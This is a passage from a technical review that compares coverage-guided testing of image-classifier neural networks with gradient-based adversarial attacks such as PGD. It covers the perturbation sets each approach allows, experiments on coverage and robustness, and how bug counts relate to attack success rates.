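The BayesWarp paper, by Duan and colleagues, compares testing with adversarial attacks in a table by process, evaluation and goal. In that table, testers explore a wide range of inputs, while attackers craft targeted, often minimal changes. Testers measure the variety of failures, the internal states they reach, closeness to the original data and usefulness for fine-tuning. Attackers measure their success rate and how large and visible the change is. Testers look for weaknesses that generalise across inputs and help to improve the model, while attackers want to know how it holds up under a specific threat model.

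Duan and colleagues support this with an experiment comparing BayesWarp with AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, using 10,000 generated samples for each. On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, BayesWarp's failures covered 763 different wrong labels on average and AutoAttack's covered 317. On CIFAR-10, which has small colour images in ten classes, the figures were 8.3 and 4.6. The gap reflects a difference in design, because BayesWarp moves to a new target on a schedule, whereas AutoAttack isn't designed to look for a second wrong label after finding the first.

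Testers are right that their aim differs from an attacker's. They try to find failures of many kinds, while an attacker needs only one failure, so in this respect testing is the harder task.

### What testers know about the network

Many testers know as much about the network as a white-box attacker does. DeepXplore, DLFuzz and BayesWarp need the weights to compute gradients. Tools guided by neuron coverage need the activations of individual neurons, and many compare these activations with a profile of the training data. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026), a comparison of 84 fuzzing set-ups, also studies "gray-box" coverage measures, which need only a summary of the network's activity, such as the activations of one late layer. Other test generators use only the network's outputs.

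Some testers can make more queries than a realistic attacker could. BayesWarp tries 10,000 changes on each seed, with no risk of being blocked. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social media site might ban someone the first time they try to upload a prohibited picture, which would leave that attacker with very few queries.

A tool may also make little use of the information it can access. DeepHunter reads activations throughout the network, which gives it close to the same access as the strongest attacker, but it never computes the gradient of the loss, and its search is mostly random.

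### What real attackers may change

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five classes, by whether the attacker chooses the starting input and by what the result must look like. The last column of the table below shows where test generators fit.

| Class | Starting input | Requirement | Example of an attack | Comparable test generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | Nobody can see the change | None found | DLFuzz, with its small distance limit |
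| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | The content stays the same | Pirated sports broadcast | DeepTest, DeepHunter |
| Non-suspicious input | Free choice | It looks like a real input | Disguise that guards do not notice | Detect |
| Content-constrained input | Free choice | It carries certain content | Spam, malware | The tool of Dunn and colleagues, which generates its own seeds of a given class |
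| Unconstrained input | Free choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone | A fuzzer looking for numerical errors |

The usual rules for PGD, which come closest to the first row, give the attacker a random image from the dataset and allow changes of at most ε. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and found none. Someone who streams a pirated boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with it. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Wind can also knock it over, so a tester has reason to include that case. Testers' changes are often closer to what real attackers do than small pixel changes are.

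Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the adversary submits unmodified images and hopes that the network gets one wrong. A software engineer would call this ordinary testing. The attack works against any network with imperfect accuracy, and it works more often if a defence against small pixel changes has made the network less accurate on normal images.

In the same paper, co-author Goodfellow argues instead that, for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models. The fast gradient sign method produces only one of the vast number of possible images near each seed, yet most undefended networks misclassify it.

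Vekariya and colleagues give the testers' argument against distance limits. Earlier fuzzers often discard an image if it is too far from its seed in an ℓp distance, a family that includes ℓ∞ and ordinary Euclidean distance (ℓ2). Vekariya and colleagues drop this filter because it can exclude lighting changes, weather effects and motion blur, which affect the whole image and which a car's camera will encounter. In one of their examples, an automatic contrast adjustment causes a network to classify a house number 6 as a 5, although a person can still read it easily.

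They regard ℓp limits as typical of adversarial work, and so use their decision to drop the limits to set testing apart from it. Their objection to the limits is sound, but Gilmer and colleagues raised much the same objection from the security side eight years earlier. Dropping the limits separates testing from one common set of attack rules, not from attacks in general. Without a distance limit, testers also need another way to make sure that the correct label has not changed.

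### Neither set of changes contains the other

Dunn and colleagues describe both kinds of change in one notation. A function t takes the seed x and a parameter p and returns a new image, and a constraint d decides which values of p to allow. The perturbation set is then

S(x) = { t(x, p) : d(p) is true }

For PGD, p contains one number per pixel, t(x, p) = x + p, and d allows p if all its numbers are from −ε to ε. For rotation, p is an angle, and d might allow up to 30° in either direction.

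Some testers' sets of permitted changes fit inside an attacker's. A brightness shift of at most ε changes each pixel by at most ε, so PGD with the same per-pixel limit could produce it. A tester who used only such shifts would have a strictly smaller set of permitted changes than the attacker.

Moving the picture is different. Suppose that a tester shifts an image sideways by a fraction s of a pixel. Linear interpolation, a common way to compute the result, gives a pixel with value a and a neighbour with value b the new value

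(1 − s)a + sb

The pixel changes by s|b − a|, which is at most s because pixel values run from 0 to 1. With ε = 16/255, or about 0.06, the shifted image always stays inside the ℓ∞ set if it moves by less than a sixteenth of a pixel. A shift of a whole pixel changes a pixel at a sharp edge between black and white by 1, the largest possible ℓ∞ distance. Gilmer and colleagues note that a one-pixel shift is subtle to a person but large in any ℓp distance for most images.

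Conversely, PGD can brighten one pixel of a plain grey sky by 0.01 and darken the next by the same amount. No rotation, shift or blur of the original produces that pattern. PGD can change each of the 784 pixels in a digit image separately, whereas rotating and shifting the image takes only three parameters, an angle and two distances. Almost none of the images in the ℓ∞ set are therefore rotations or shifts of the seed.

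A larger ε does not solve the problem. Dunn and colleagues built a tool that can change the shape, position or colour of objects by adjusting the inner layers of an image generator. Across 1,000 seeds, every test image it made exceeded the usual pixel limits of 16/255 in ℓ∞ distance and 3 in Euclidean distance. Often at least one pixel had gone from one extreme to the other, and an ℓ∞ limit large enough to allow that would allow any image. A pixel change with a Euclidean length of only 22 can turn a picture into one of another class.

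The tool finds failures by following the network's gradient back through the generator. It targets a chosen label and uses all the weights, so it differs from an ordinary white-box attack mainly in the changes it permits.

Those changes can reveal faults that a pixel pattern would not. Dunn and colleagues trained one network to tell palaces from castles by whether the sky was clear or cloudy. In about 70% of the tests they generated for it, the sky changed in the direction that exposed the fault. A pixel attack could also have made the network fail, but a faint pattern would not have shown that the network relied on the sky. The method did less well on a network that told mugs from cups by which side the handle was on, exposing the fault in only about 15% of the tests.

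If the attackers' set contained the testers' changes, networks that withstand attacks should also withstand tests. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tried rotations of up to 30° combined with shifts of up to about a tenth of the image. They counted an image as correct only if the network got it right at every point on a grid of these changes. On handwritten digits, an ordinary network got 26.0% of images correct by this measure, and an adversarially trained one got 1.2%. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the score slightly, from 2.8% to 6.0%. When Engstrom and colleagues added PGD's pixel changes to the rotations and shifts, the combined loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses, as one would expect if the two kinds of change exploit different weaknesses.

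Gilmer and colleagues needed even less to defeat an adversarially trained digit classifier, which other researchers had repeatedly tried and failed to break within its ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. Gilmer's team drew a line at a random angle across the image, leaving the digit readable, and checked the classifier's answer. They found an error after a median of six queries. This is not hardness inversion, because drawing a line is not a weaker version of changing each pixel by at most 0.3, but it shows that a network can pass a well-run PGD evaluation and still fail simple tests.

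### Sampling and the worst case

Engstrom and colleagues also searched the same rotations and shifts in several ways, which isolates the effect of the search. They tried one random change per image, the worst of ten random changes, 200 gradient steps, and a full grid of 31 angles and 5 shifts in each direction, or 775 combinations. These are the accuracies of ordinary networks:

| Search | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
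|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random change | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random changes | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 changes | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

For the same CIFAR-10 network and the same permitted changes, a tester who tried one random change on each image would report an accuracy of 61%, while someone who looked for the worst change would report 3%. A low failure count from a sampled test may therefore be a poor guide to how many images an attacker could exploit.

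The failures are also spread unevenly across images. If each CIFAR-10 image failed under 39% of the changes, only 0.609¹⁰, or 0.7%, of the images would remain correct after ten independent draws. In fact 20.1% did, so some images must fail under many changes and others under few.

Rotating a picture cuts off its corners, so the network may fail because part of the object is missing. Engstrom and colleagues checked this by training networks on images with a black border that kept the whole picture in view. Accuracy on the grid was still only 6.6% for CIFAR-10 and 15.4% for ImageNet.

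Robustness researchers sample too. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which applies fifteen kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images. The corruptions fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression), and each comes in five strengths. For a corruption c, the score of a network f is

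CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)

where E is the error rate at strength s and AlexNet is an older network that serves as a yardstick. The final score is the average over the fifteen corruptions. Many of these changes are ones that testers use, and Vekariya and colleagues cite the benchmark in support of their own choice.

ImageNet-C uses the same images for every network, so it measures average performance, not worst-case performance. This suits a camera in fog, because fog is not tailored to a particular network's weaknesses. But developers could also prepare for such a test. Gilmer and colleagues explain that if a procedure does not use the defender's model, it produces a fixed distribution of inputs, and the defender can train on samples from it. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore ask researchers not to train on the benchmark's corruptions.

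Researchers in both fields thus choose to sample, although testers do so more often. Dunn and colleagues use gradients to find their tests, while ImageNet-C does not adapt to the network.

### Can gradients search over rotation and blur?

The claim by Yang and colleagues that gradient methods cannot perform rotation or blur holds only for attacks that adjust each pixel separately. A search that varies the angle φ of a rotation does have a gradient to follow. By the chain rule,

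∂J/∂φ = Σᵢ (∂J/∂x′ᵢ) · (∂x′ᵢ/∂φ)

The first factor is the pixel gradient, which every white-box gradient attack computes. The second is the rate at which pixel i changes as the image rotates.

For the sideways shift, the new pixel value is (1 − s)a + sb, so the second factor, its derivative with respect to s, is b − a. Rotation is similar but interpolates between four neighbouring pixels, and the derivative may jump where a point crosses from one group of neighbours to the next. For blur, a tester can mix the original x with a blurred copy B(x) in proportion s, and the derivative is B(x) − x.

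Engstrom and colleagues used this principle in their gradient search, which moved and rotated images with an existing differentiable module. The changes without a useful gradient are choices between separate options, such as whether to rotate or blur an image, or how many whole pixels to shift it.

Yang and colleagues also compared two versions of DeepHunter. One could only alter contrast, brightness, noise and individual pixel values, which they class as differentiable changes, and the other could only blur, shift, scale, shear or rotate the image. They found no significant difference in how often the tests caused errors (p = 0.45). This result does not show whether gradients would help, because both versions apply their changes at random.

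In practice, the gradient helped very little. On CIFAR-10, the network still classified 62.7% of images correctly after 200 gradient steps, while ten random guesses reduced its accuracy to 20.1%. By Gilmer and colleagues' criterion, this is a hardness inversion, because the search with access to the weights did worse than the one that used only the outputs.

When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift, they found many separate peaks, a lot of them low. On handwritten digits they also found large flat regions, where the gradient doesn't show which way to go. Suppose the loss peaks at 4°, where the network classifies the image correctly, and again at 22°, where it misclassifies it. Gradient ascent from 0° stops at 4° and misses the error, but a grid search that tries every second degree from −30° to 30° finds it at 22°.

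The loss also has many peaks in pixel space, but in earlier experiments they tended to be of similar height, so it matters less which one PGD reaches. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that having only three parameters makes low peaks a more serious obstacle. The small number of parameters also makes an exhaustive search feasible. The grid takes at most 775 runs of the network per image, whereas a grid with only two values for each pixel of a digit image would have 2⁷⁸⁴ points.

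Gradients could still be used for rotation. A search could run gradient ascent from each of ten random guesses and keep the worst image seen along the way, including the starting guesses. This would do at least as well as the ten guesses alone but take more computation. But rotation has so few parameters that random sampling already works well, and a grid works even better. For an image generator, which has far too many parameters for a grid, Dunn and colleagues return to gradients.

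## Do coverage-guided tests find failures that gradient attacks miss?

A coverage-guided tool could complement a gradient attack by finding failures from seeds where the attack finds none, or by finding other kinds of failure from the same seeds. Most published experiments measure something simpler, the share of generated images that a network gets wrong, and gradient attacks usually achieve a higher share.

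### PGD against DeepHunter

Yan and colleagues ran DeepHunter and PGD on eight networks. Three classify handwritten digits, two classify CIFAR-10 images and three read house numbers in street photographs. Each method generated 1,000 images per network.

| Network | Images | DeepHunter: errors | PGD: errors | DeepHunter: average ℓ∞ distance | PGD: average ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | Digits | 92.5% | 100% | 0.986 | 0.3 |
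| LeNet-4 | Digits | 90.0% | 100% | 0.983 | 0.3 |
| LeNet-5 | Digits | 84.3% | 100% | 0.963 | 0.3 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 88.7% | 3.114 | 0.031 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 99.8% | 3.242 | 0.031 |
| SADL-1 | House numbers | 61.7% | 100% | 0.689 | 0.031 |
| SADL-2 | House numbers | 92.4% | 99.9% | 0.714 | 0.031 |
| SADL-3 | House numbers | 64.4% | 100% | 0.675 | 0.031 |

PGD had the higher error rate on seven of the eight networks. On five of them, every PGD image caused an error, so no seed in that sample was left for DeepHunter alone to succeed on. The exception was VGG-16, where DeepHunter caused 944 errors and PGD caused 887. If both methods made one image from each of the same 1,000 seeds, DeepHunter must have succeeded on at least 57 seeds where PGD failed.

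However, the two methods did not have equal limits. According to the paper's text, both had the same ℓ∞ limit, DeepHunter's default of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the distances in the table do not match it. PGD changed pixels by 0.3 on the digits and by 0.031 (about 8/255) elsewhere, while DeepHunter's averages are all above 0.6. Yan and colleagues attribute DeepHunter's large distances to rotations and shifts, and concede that ℓ∞ distance measures such changes poorly. The CIFAR-10 values above 3 are too large for pixels that run from 0 to 1. Those networks probably take rescaled images, so part of the hundredfold gap may be a difference in units.

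DeepHunter could therefore change images in more ways than PGD, yet it caused fewer errors on seven networks. The wider range of changes may explain why it did better than PGD on VGG-16. That result is not a hardness inversion in Gilmer and colleagues' sense, because PGD could not have produced DeepHunter's rotated images.

The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of coverage itself, because the two methods also differ in the changes they may make to an input and in their use of gradients. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

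Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on thirteen trained networks, adding satellite photographs, a larger network called ResNet-56 and the fast gradient sign method. The gradient methods again caused errors on a larger share of their images (p < 0.001). If the methods were equally good, chance would produce such a large gap less than once in a thousand experiments, but the p-value does not measure the gap's size. Rotation and blur do not seem to have held DeepHunter back, since the version without them did no better.

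Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two approaches uncover different defects, because networks retrained on gradient attacks still failed on DeepHunter's images, even when DeepHunter could only alter pixel values. They describe the image changes as the same in both cases, but the permitted sizes were different. By default, DeepHunter can change every pixel by up to about 51 of 255 brightness levels, or a few pixels by any amount. The gradient methods could change each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by at most 16 levels. The same weakness could explain why a network withstands a change of 16 levels but fails at 50. A better test would give PGD the same limits as DeepHunter and list the seeds on which only DeepHunter succeeds.

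### Adding coverage to an attack

The effect of coverage is easier to see when everything else stays the same. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, added a coverage term to two existing attacks, PGD and the attack of Carlini and Wagner. For the latter, the search becomes

minimise α · L(f(x + δ), y) + ‖δ‖∞ + λ · Σₗ D(outₗ(x + δ), U)

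L is a loss that gets smaller as the network moves away from the correct label y, and ‖δ‖∞ is the ℓ∞ distance from the seed. In the last term, which is new, outₗ lists how active the neurons in each layer l are, U is a perfectly even distribution of activity, and D measures how far outₗ is from U. D is large when a few neurons account for most of a layer's activity, so reducing it spreads the activity out and activates more neurons. The weight λ controls how much this matters compared with causing an error.

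Harel-Canada and colleagues tried λ = 0 and then powers of ten from 1 to 100,000 on six classifiers and two steering networks. They generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. The new term did what it was meant to do: with an activation threshold of 0.2, neuron coverage rose by an average of 17% of its original value. But the attacks became less successful:

| λ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
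|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

These figures are evidence against the idea that activating new neurons leads to errors the loss gradient would miss. If it did, a small amount of coverage guidance should have helped, but average success had already fallen by 12 percentage points at λ = 1. The figures do not prove that coverage itself is harmful, because any unrelated goal with enough weight would slow an attack down.

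The correlations suggest a weak link between coverage and attack success rather than a harmful one. Harel-Canada and colleagues calculated the correlation across the test sets for each network, attack and activation threshold. Of the 64 correlations, 33 were negative and only two were strongly positive (0.7 or more, by their definition). Both strong correlations came from one digit classifier under Carlini and Wagner's attack. Under PGD, the same classifier gave −0.16 and −0.10 at the same thresholds. Averaged over the networks, the correlation was between −0.1 and 0.1 in seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold.

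Harel-Canada and colleagues analysed test sets from DeepXplore and DeepTest in the same way and found no strong positive correlation between coverage and failures for either tool. This addresses the possible objection that DeepXplore raises coverage differently, by targeting one inactive neuron at a time.

Yan and colleagues did the opposite experiment, changing the gradient attack to limit the change in coverage while it looked for an error. The attack still succeeded almost 100% of the time on all their networks and datasets. Many failures therefore add little to coverage, and a fuzzer that keeps an image for further changes only when coverage rises could discard the intermediate images that lead to them.

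Yang and colleagues tested whether coverage at least identifies the more useful failures. They divided the training images into batches, randomly changed the images in each batch, and kept those that the current network misclassified. After each batch they retrained the network, in one version of the experiment using only the failures that raised coverage and in the other only those that did not. They then compared the networks on eleven measures, such as the error rate under attack and the confidence in wrong answers. A rank test showed no significant difference on any of them, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487 (0.245 for the error rate).

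Both groups in this experiment consisted entirely of failures, so the comparison was a fair way to check whether coverage could pick out the better ones. The result doesn't prove that the groups were equally useful, because a test of this kind can miss a small difference, and two of the p-values were as low as 0.079. But the experiment found no evidence of a benefit that would justify the extra work of measuring coverage.

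### Does coverage predict robustness?

Much of the early evidence for coverage measures came from testing whether adversarial examples raise coverage. In DeepGauge, Ma and colleagues introduced several of these measures and found that most of them rose when they added adversarial examples to ordinary test sets. This shows that adversarial examples often activate a network in unusual ways. It doesn't show that unusual activations usually belong to adversarial examples, which is what a search guided by coverage assumes.

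Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for a relationship between coverage and robustness across 100 networks. They trained 25 networks on digits and CIFAR-10 images and attacked each one with the fast gradient sign method, Carlini and Wagner's attack and JSMA, which changes the most influential pixels one after another. They then retrained each network separately on the adversarial examples from each attack, which produced the other 75.

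For these networks they computed 25 measures, of which eight were coverage measures and two were estimates of robustness that do not depend on a particular attack. One of these estimates, CLEVER, approximates a distance from the seed within which no adversarial example exists. The other, the Lipschitz constant, limits how fast the network's output can change as the input changes. Dong and colleagues compared the measures using Kendall's rank correlation, which takes every pair of networks and checks whether two measures put them in the same order:

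τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

The value is 1 if the network with more coverage is always the more robust one, −1 if it is always the less robust one, and about 0 if coverage and robustness are unrelated. The study found only a limited correlation and concluded that improving coverage does not help improve robustness. Because its attacks had no coverage term, it tested coverage as a measure of quality, not as a guide for search.

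Yan and colleagues used the same statistic on their own networks. They added 250 coverage-raising images to the training data, retrained the network, and repeated this until they had added 2,500. Coverage kept rising, but none of their eleven measures of quality under attack improved steadily. Across all their networks, every correlation between a coverage measure and a quality measure was between −0.4 and 0.4.

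The coverage measures were not always consistent with one another either. Yan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between two measures that count unusually high activations, but a correlation of −0.35 between neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.3 and at a threshold of 0.9. Test data that looks more thorough at one threshold may therefore look less thorough at the other, and the definition of neuron coverage doesn't specify which threshold is right.

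Li and colleagues raised a further doubt in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). As Yan and colleagues summarise it, the failures that earlier papers had credited to high coverage were more likely due to a search already aimed at adversarial examples. DLFuzz, for example, has an objective that rewards both rival labels and active neurons, so its failures could come from the reward for rival labels alone.

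Li and colleagues also examined natural (unaltered) images. According to Xie and colleagues, they compared test sets of the same size on which the network had different error rates, and the existing coverage measures did not reliably tell these sets apart, which is a serious problem for a measure of test quality. Partly in response, Xie and colleagues designed a measure that follows the neurons that contribute most to a decision. They report that it does distinguish such sets by the number of natural errors they contain. However, this result is about measuring finished test sets, and it does not show that a search guided by the new measure would find failures that PGD misses.

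### Why failures remain in covered regions

A test can expose a mistake in a line of an ordinary program only if it executes that line. In a neural network, however, almost every neuron takes part in processing every image, so a test can reveal a new failure without activating any neuron that earlier tests hadn't.

The three-pixel classifier shows how an attack can avoid new coverage. Suppose one of its neurons computes the average brightness, (a + b + c)/3, and a tester measures coverage by that neuron alone. The seed (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) has an average of 0.5 and a score of 0.6. An attacker can darken a by ε, brighten b by ε and leave c as it is. The average stays at 0.5, so coverage doesn't change, but the score falls by 2ε + ε = 3ε and reaches zero at ε = 0.2. The attacker needed only 0.15 without the restriction, so keeping the neuron constant makes the attack slightly harder but doesn't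 prevent it.

A tester trying to raise coverage in this example would brighten or darken the image, since both produce new outputs from the brightness neuron. Brightening leads away from the error, and darkening reaches it only after a change of 0.3.

Real networks have many more neurons, but their inputs also have many more pixels, and coverage does not require any neuron to stay constant. One common measure divides each neuron's normal range into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. These sections divide the space of possible activations into cells, and an attacker can change the input without adding coverage as long as the activations stay in the same cell. Li and colleagues argued that adversarial examples lie in almost every cell. If so, a correctly classified image in a cell is little evidence that the cell contains no failures, and a tool that moves on to an untested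 cell may miss many failures in the cells it has already reached.

Smaller cells do not solve the problem. Yan and colleagues tried a measure that records which two neurons are most active in each layer and counts the distinct patterns. The count rose almost in proportion to the number of images, and just as fast with unaltered seeds as with adversarial examples, so the measure was in effect counting images. At the other extreme, the original training data for one of their digit classifiers already activated every neuron at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, so a tester measuring coverage at those thresholds would have no reason to generate new inputs.

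Harel-Canada and colleagues add that full neuron coverage could leave most combinations of features untested even if every neuron detected one meaningful thing. If one neuron in a driving network detects vehicles and another detects stop signs, a single picture with a vehicle and a stop sign activates both. The tester then has full coverage of the two neurons without having tried a vehicle alone, a stop sign alone or an empty road. With n neurons there are 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive ones, but the one in which all are active is enough for 100% coverage. They also doubt that neurons are the right units, because many respond to several unrelated things. In one published example, the same neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars.

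The analogy with ordinary programs may be weaker than it looks. Yan and colleagues cite many studies that link higher code coverage to better software, but Harel-Canada and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found that code coverage does not correlate strongly with how well a set of tests works. If code coverage is an unreliable sign of good tests even for ordinary programs, there was less reason to expect much from neuron coverage.

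### Neural Coverage and the order of the tests

Yuan and colleagues accepted several of these criticisms and proposed a different measure in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2023). Their measure, Neural Coverage, has no threshold and takes into account how neurons vary together. For a layer l with m neurons,

NLCₗ = (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(oᵢ, oⱼ)|

where oᵢ is the output of neuron i over all the tests. The covariance, cov, is positive if two neurons tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, the average squared distance from its mean. Neural Coverage for the whole network is the sum over its layers. It is high when the tests make the neurons' outputs vary widely.

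Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that this value can fall when a tester adds tests. Take a single neuron and two tests on which it outputs 10 and −10. The mean is 0, so the variance is

(10² + 10²) / 2 = 100

Two more tests give outputs of 5 and −5, and the variance drops:

(10² + 10² + 5² + 5²) / 4 = 62.5

The larger test set contains every test in the smaller one, and the new tests may be useful boundary cases, yet the larger set is rated less thorough by this measure.

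Yuan and colleagues' remedy was to update the value only when it rises and to ignore any test that would lower it. But the value then depends on the order of the tests. In the example, when the tests with outputs of 10 and −10 come first, the value stays at 100 and the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 are ignored. If those two come first instead, they give a value of 25, which the other two raise to 62.5, and all four count.

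Kim and colleagues measured the effect on real networks by shuffling the standard test images 20 times. The lowest value was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. These gaps are far smaller than in the four-test example, but they could easily reverse the ranking of two test sets with similar scores.

They found two other weaknesses in the formula. The last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case they tried, so the measure mostly described that layer, although it was meant to describe all of them. The sum also doesn't show which neurons vary together. Suppose three neurons each have a variance of 4. In one network, the first two have a covariance of 1 and so do the last two. In another, only the first and third are related, with a covariance of 2. The absolute values add up to 16 in both cases. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing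 the sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which would be 56 for the first network and 48 for the second. They admit that the determinant can also fall when a tester adds tests, and that it takes longer to compute.

Kim and colleagues also criticize how Yuan and colleagues evaluated the measure. The evaluation assumed that a set of successful adversarial examples should have higher coverage than the ordinary test set, but Kim and colleagues reply that coverage is different from the ability to expose failures. A single test that crashes a program usually covers less of it than a thorough set of tests that all pass.

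This reply also suggests that PGD's higher error rate does not refute coverage if coverage measures how thoroughly someone has tested a network, just as a quick crash does not make a thorough set of software tests worthless. But thoroughness is valuable in ordinary software because untested code can hide faults, so defenders of coverage still have to show that networks hide faults in regions the tests have not covered. Kim and colleagues recommend checking coverage measures against real or deliberately introduced faults.

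They ran a small experiment of this kind to test another of Yuan and colleagues' assumptions, that an ordinary test set exposes more faults than one whose images have adversarial changes too weak to alter any prediction. They took 101 copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier, each with an artificial fault that imitates a developer's mistake, and counted how many copies each test set exposed as faulty. The ordinary images exposed 44 and the changed images 46. This difference is too small to show that the changed images are better, but it does show that ordinary images do not always expose more faults.

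Yuan and colleagues also used Neural Coverage to guide the generation of new inputs, and Kim and colleagues describe that part of the work as properly designed. It bears more directly on finding failures, and Neural Coverage did better than the other coverage measures. But that is a modest result if the other measures do not help a search, and comparing coverage measures with each other cannot show that any of them finds failures a gradient attack would miss.

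### Are the failures more diverse?

The remaining defence is that a tester wants varied failures, and that a high error rate can come from one kind of failure repeated many times. For coverage in particular, Harel-Canada and colleagues checked whether tests with more coverage lead to a more even spread of predicted labels. They measured evenness by

E = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ / log K

where pₖ is the share of images that the network assigns to label k, and K is the number of labels. E is 1 if every label is equally common and 0 if the network always gives the same one. For the steering networks, they divided the possible angles into 25 intervals and treated each interval as a label.

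Only three of the 64 correlations between coverage and the evenness of output labels were strongly positive, and 21 were negative. Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising coverage biases the outputs towards certain labels. Their table supports a weaker conclusion, that coverage had little consistent effect on the spread of labels, because the correlation averaged over networks was slightly positive for both attacks at every threshold.

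A separate experiment shows one way the bias can arise. Harel-Canada and colleagues first measured how many neurons each digit activated in one of their classifiers. Images of 8 tended to activate the most and images of 6 the fewest. They then took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them with the coverage term switched on. Coverage rose by about 40%, but the network now labelled 45% of the images as 8, because making an image look like an 8 to the network was an easy way to activate more neurons.

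Diversity measured from a network's neurons can also differ from the diversity a person sees. Kim and colleagues made noisy copies of 100 random CIFAR-10 images until they had as many images as the full test set. A person would see the same 100 pictures repeated, but the average difference between the neurons' responses to the two sets was only 0.00006, on a scale where identical sets score 0. When all 100 pictures came from a single cluster of similar images, the difference was about 0.011, nearly 200 times as large. By a measure based on neurons, near-duplicates of a varied set of images can therefore seem almost as diverse as thousands of separate photographs.

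The best evidence that a testing tool's search finds more varied failures comes from BayesWarp, which does not use coverage to guide its search. In Duan and colleagues' comparison with AutoAttack, BayesWarp's failures covered roughly twice as many different wrong labels. They criticise coverage-guided tools for treating all neurons as equally important, whether or not they affect the decision.

That measure favours BayesWarp by construction, because BayesWarp's schedule makes it try new wrong labels, while AutoAttack needs only one. Comparing attack success within a strict distance limit would favour AutoAttack in the same way.

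The published comparison does not separate the effect of BayesWarp's search method from the effect of its goal, which is to reach many wrong labels. A fairer comparison would use an attack with the same goal. On CIFAR-10, an attacker could run PGD once towards each of the nine wrong labels. At 100 steps per run, this would take 900 steps per seed, compared with the 10,000 changes that BayesWarp tries. On ImageNet, 999 runs of 100 steps would take about ten times BayesWarp's budget, so the attacker would have to choose the 100 or so most promising labels. If BayesWarp still reached more labels under the same limits on changes to the image, the advantage would come from its search method.

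Even then, the number of wrong labels could differ from the number of faults. One fault, such as relying too much on the background, may make a network label a boat as a bird in front of the sky and as a deer in front of a forest. Two different faults can also lead to the same wrong label. Dunn and colleagues trained a network to tell palaces from castles, so each image has only one possible wrong label, whether the network fails because of the sky or because of a faint pixel pattern.

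## Can bug counts be compared with attack success rates?

A bug count is the number of failing inputs, whereas an attack success rate is the share of seeds that led to a failure. To convert a bug count into a success rate, a tester must know which seed each failure came from, and few papers publish this. In the survey of coverage-guided testing by Guo and colleagues, 36 studies of test generators report the number or share of failing inputs, while only three report the number of seeds that led to a failure. Some testers also use "attack success rate" to mean the number or share of failing inputs.

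### Six measures on two images

The three-pixel classifier from the earlier example computes s = 2a − b + c − 0.5 and is wrong when s is negative. Its seed (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) fails once a tester darkens the whole image by more than 0.3, so 1,000 random brightness shifts between −0.4 and 0.4 give about 125 failures. A second seed, (0.6, 0.4, 0.6), scores 0.9 and fails only after darkening by more than 0.45, so another 1,000 shifts in the same range give no failures.

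A tester starts from N correctly classified seeds and generates mᵢ inputs from seed i, of which Fᵢ fail. K seeds have at least one failure. An attacker starts from T test images, of which the network classifies C correctly. The attack finds an error for A of those C images. In the table, the attacker may change only the brightness, by up to 0.4.

| Measure | Formula | Result for the two seeds |
|---|---|---|
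| Number of failures | F = Σ Fᵢ | about 125 |
| Share of generated inputs that fail | F / Σ mᵢ | about 6% |
| Share of seeds with a failure | K / N | 50% |
| Number of distinct faults | Groups of failures with the same cause | 1 (low scores for dark images) |
| Attack success rate | A / C | 50% |
| Robust accuracy | (C − A) / T | 50% |

If the attacker could change each pixel separately by up to 0.4, both seeds would fail, so the success rate would be 100% and the robust accuracy 0%.

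The last two measures convert into each other if the ordinary accuracy is known:

robust accuracy = (C / T) · (1 − A / C) = ordinary accuracy · (1 − attack success rate)

Some authors count images that the network already got wrong as successes, and then robust accuracy is simply one minus the success rate.

The share of seeds with a failure is also an attack success rate if the tester and the attacker allow the same changes, use the same oracle and try every seed. If a tool skips some seeds, its figure is only a lower limit on the share of all seeds that can fail.

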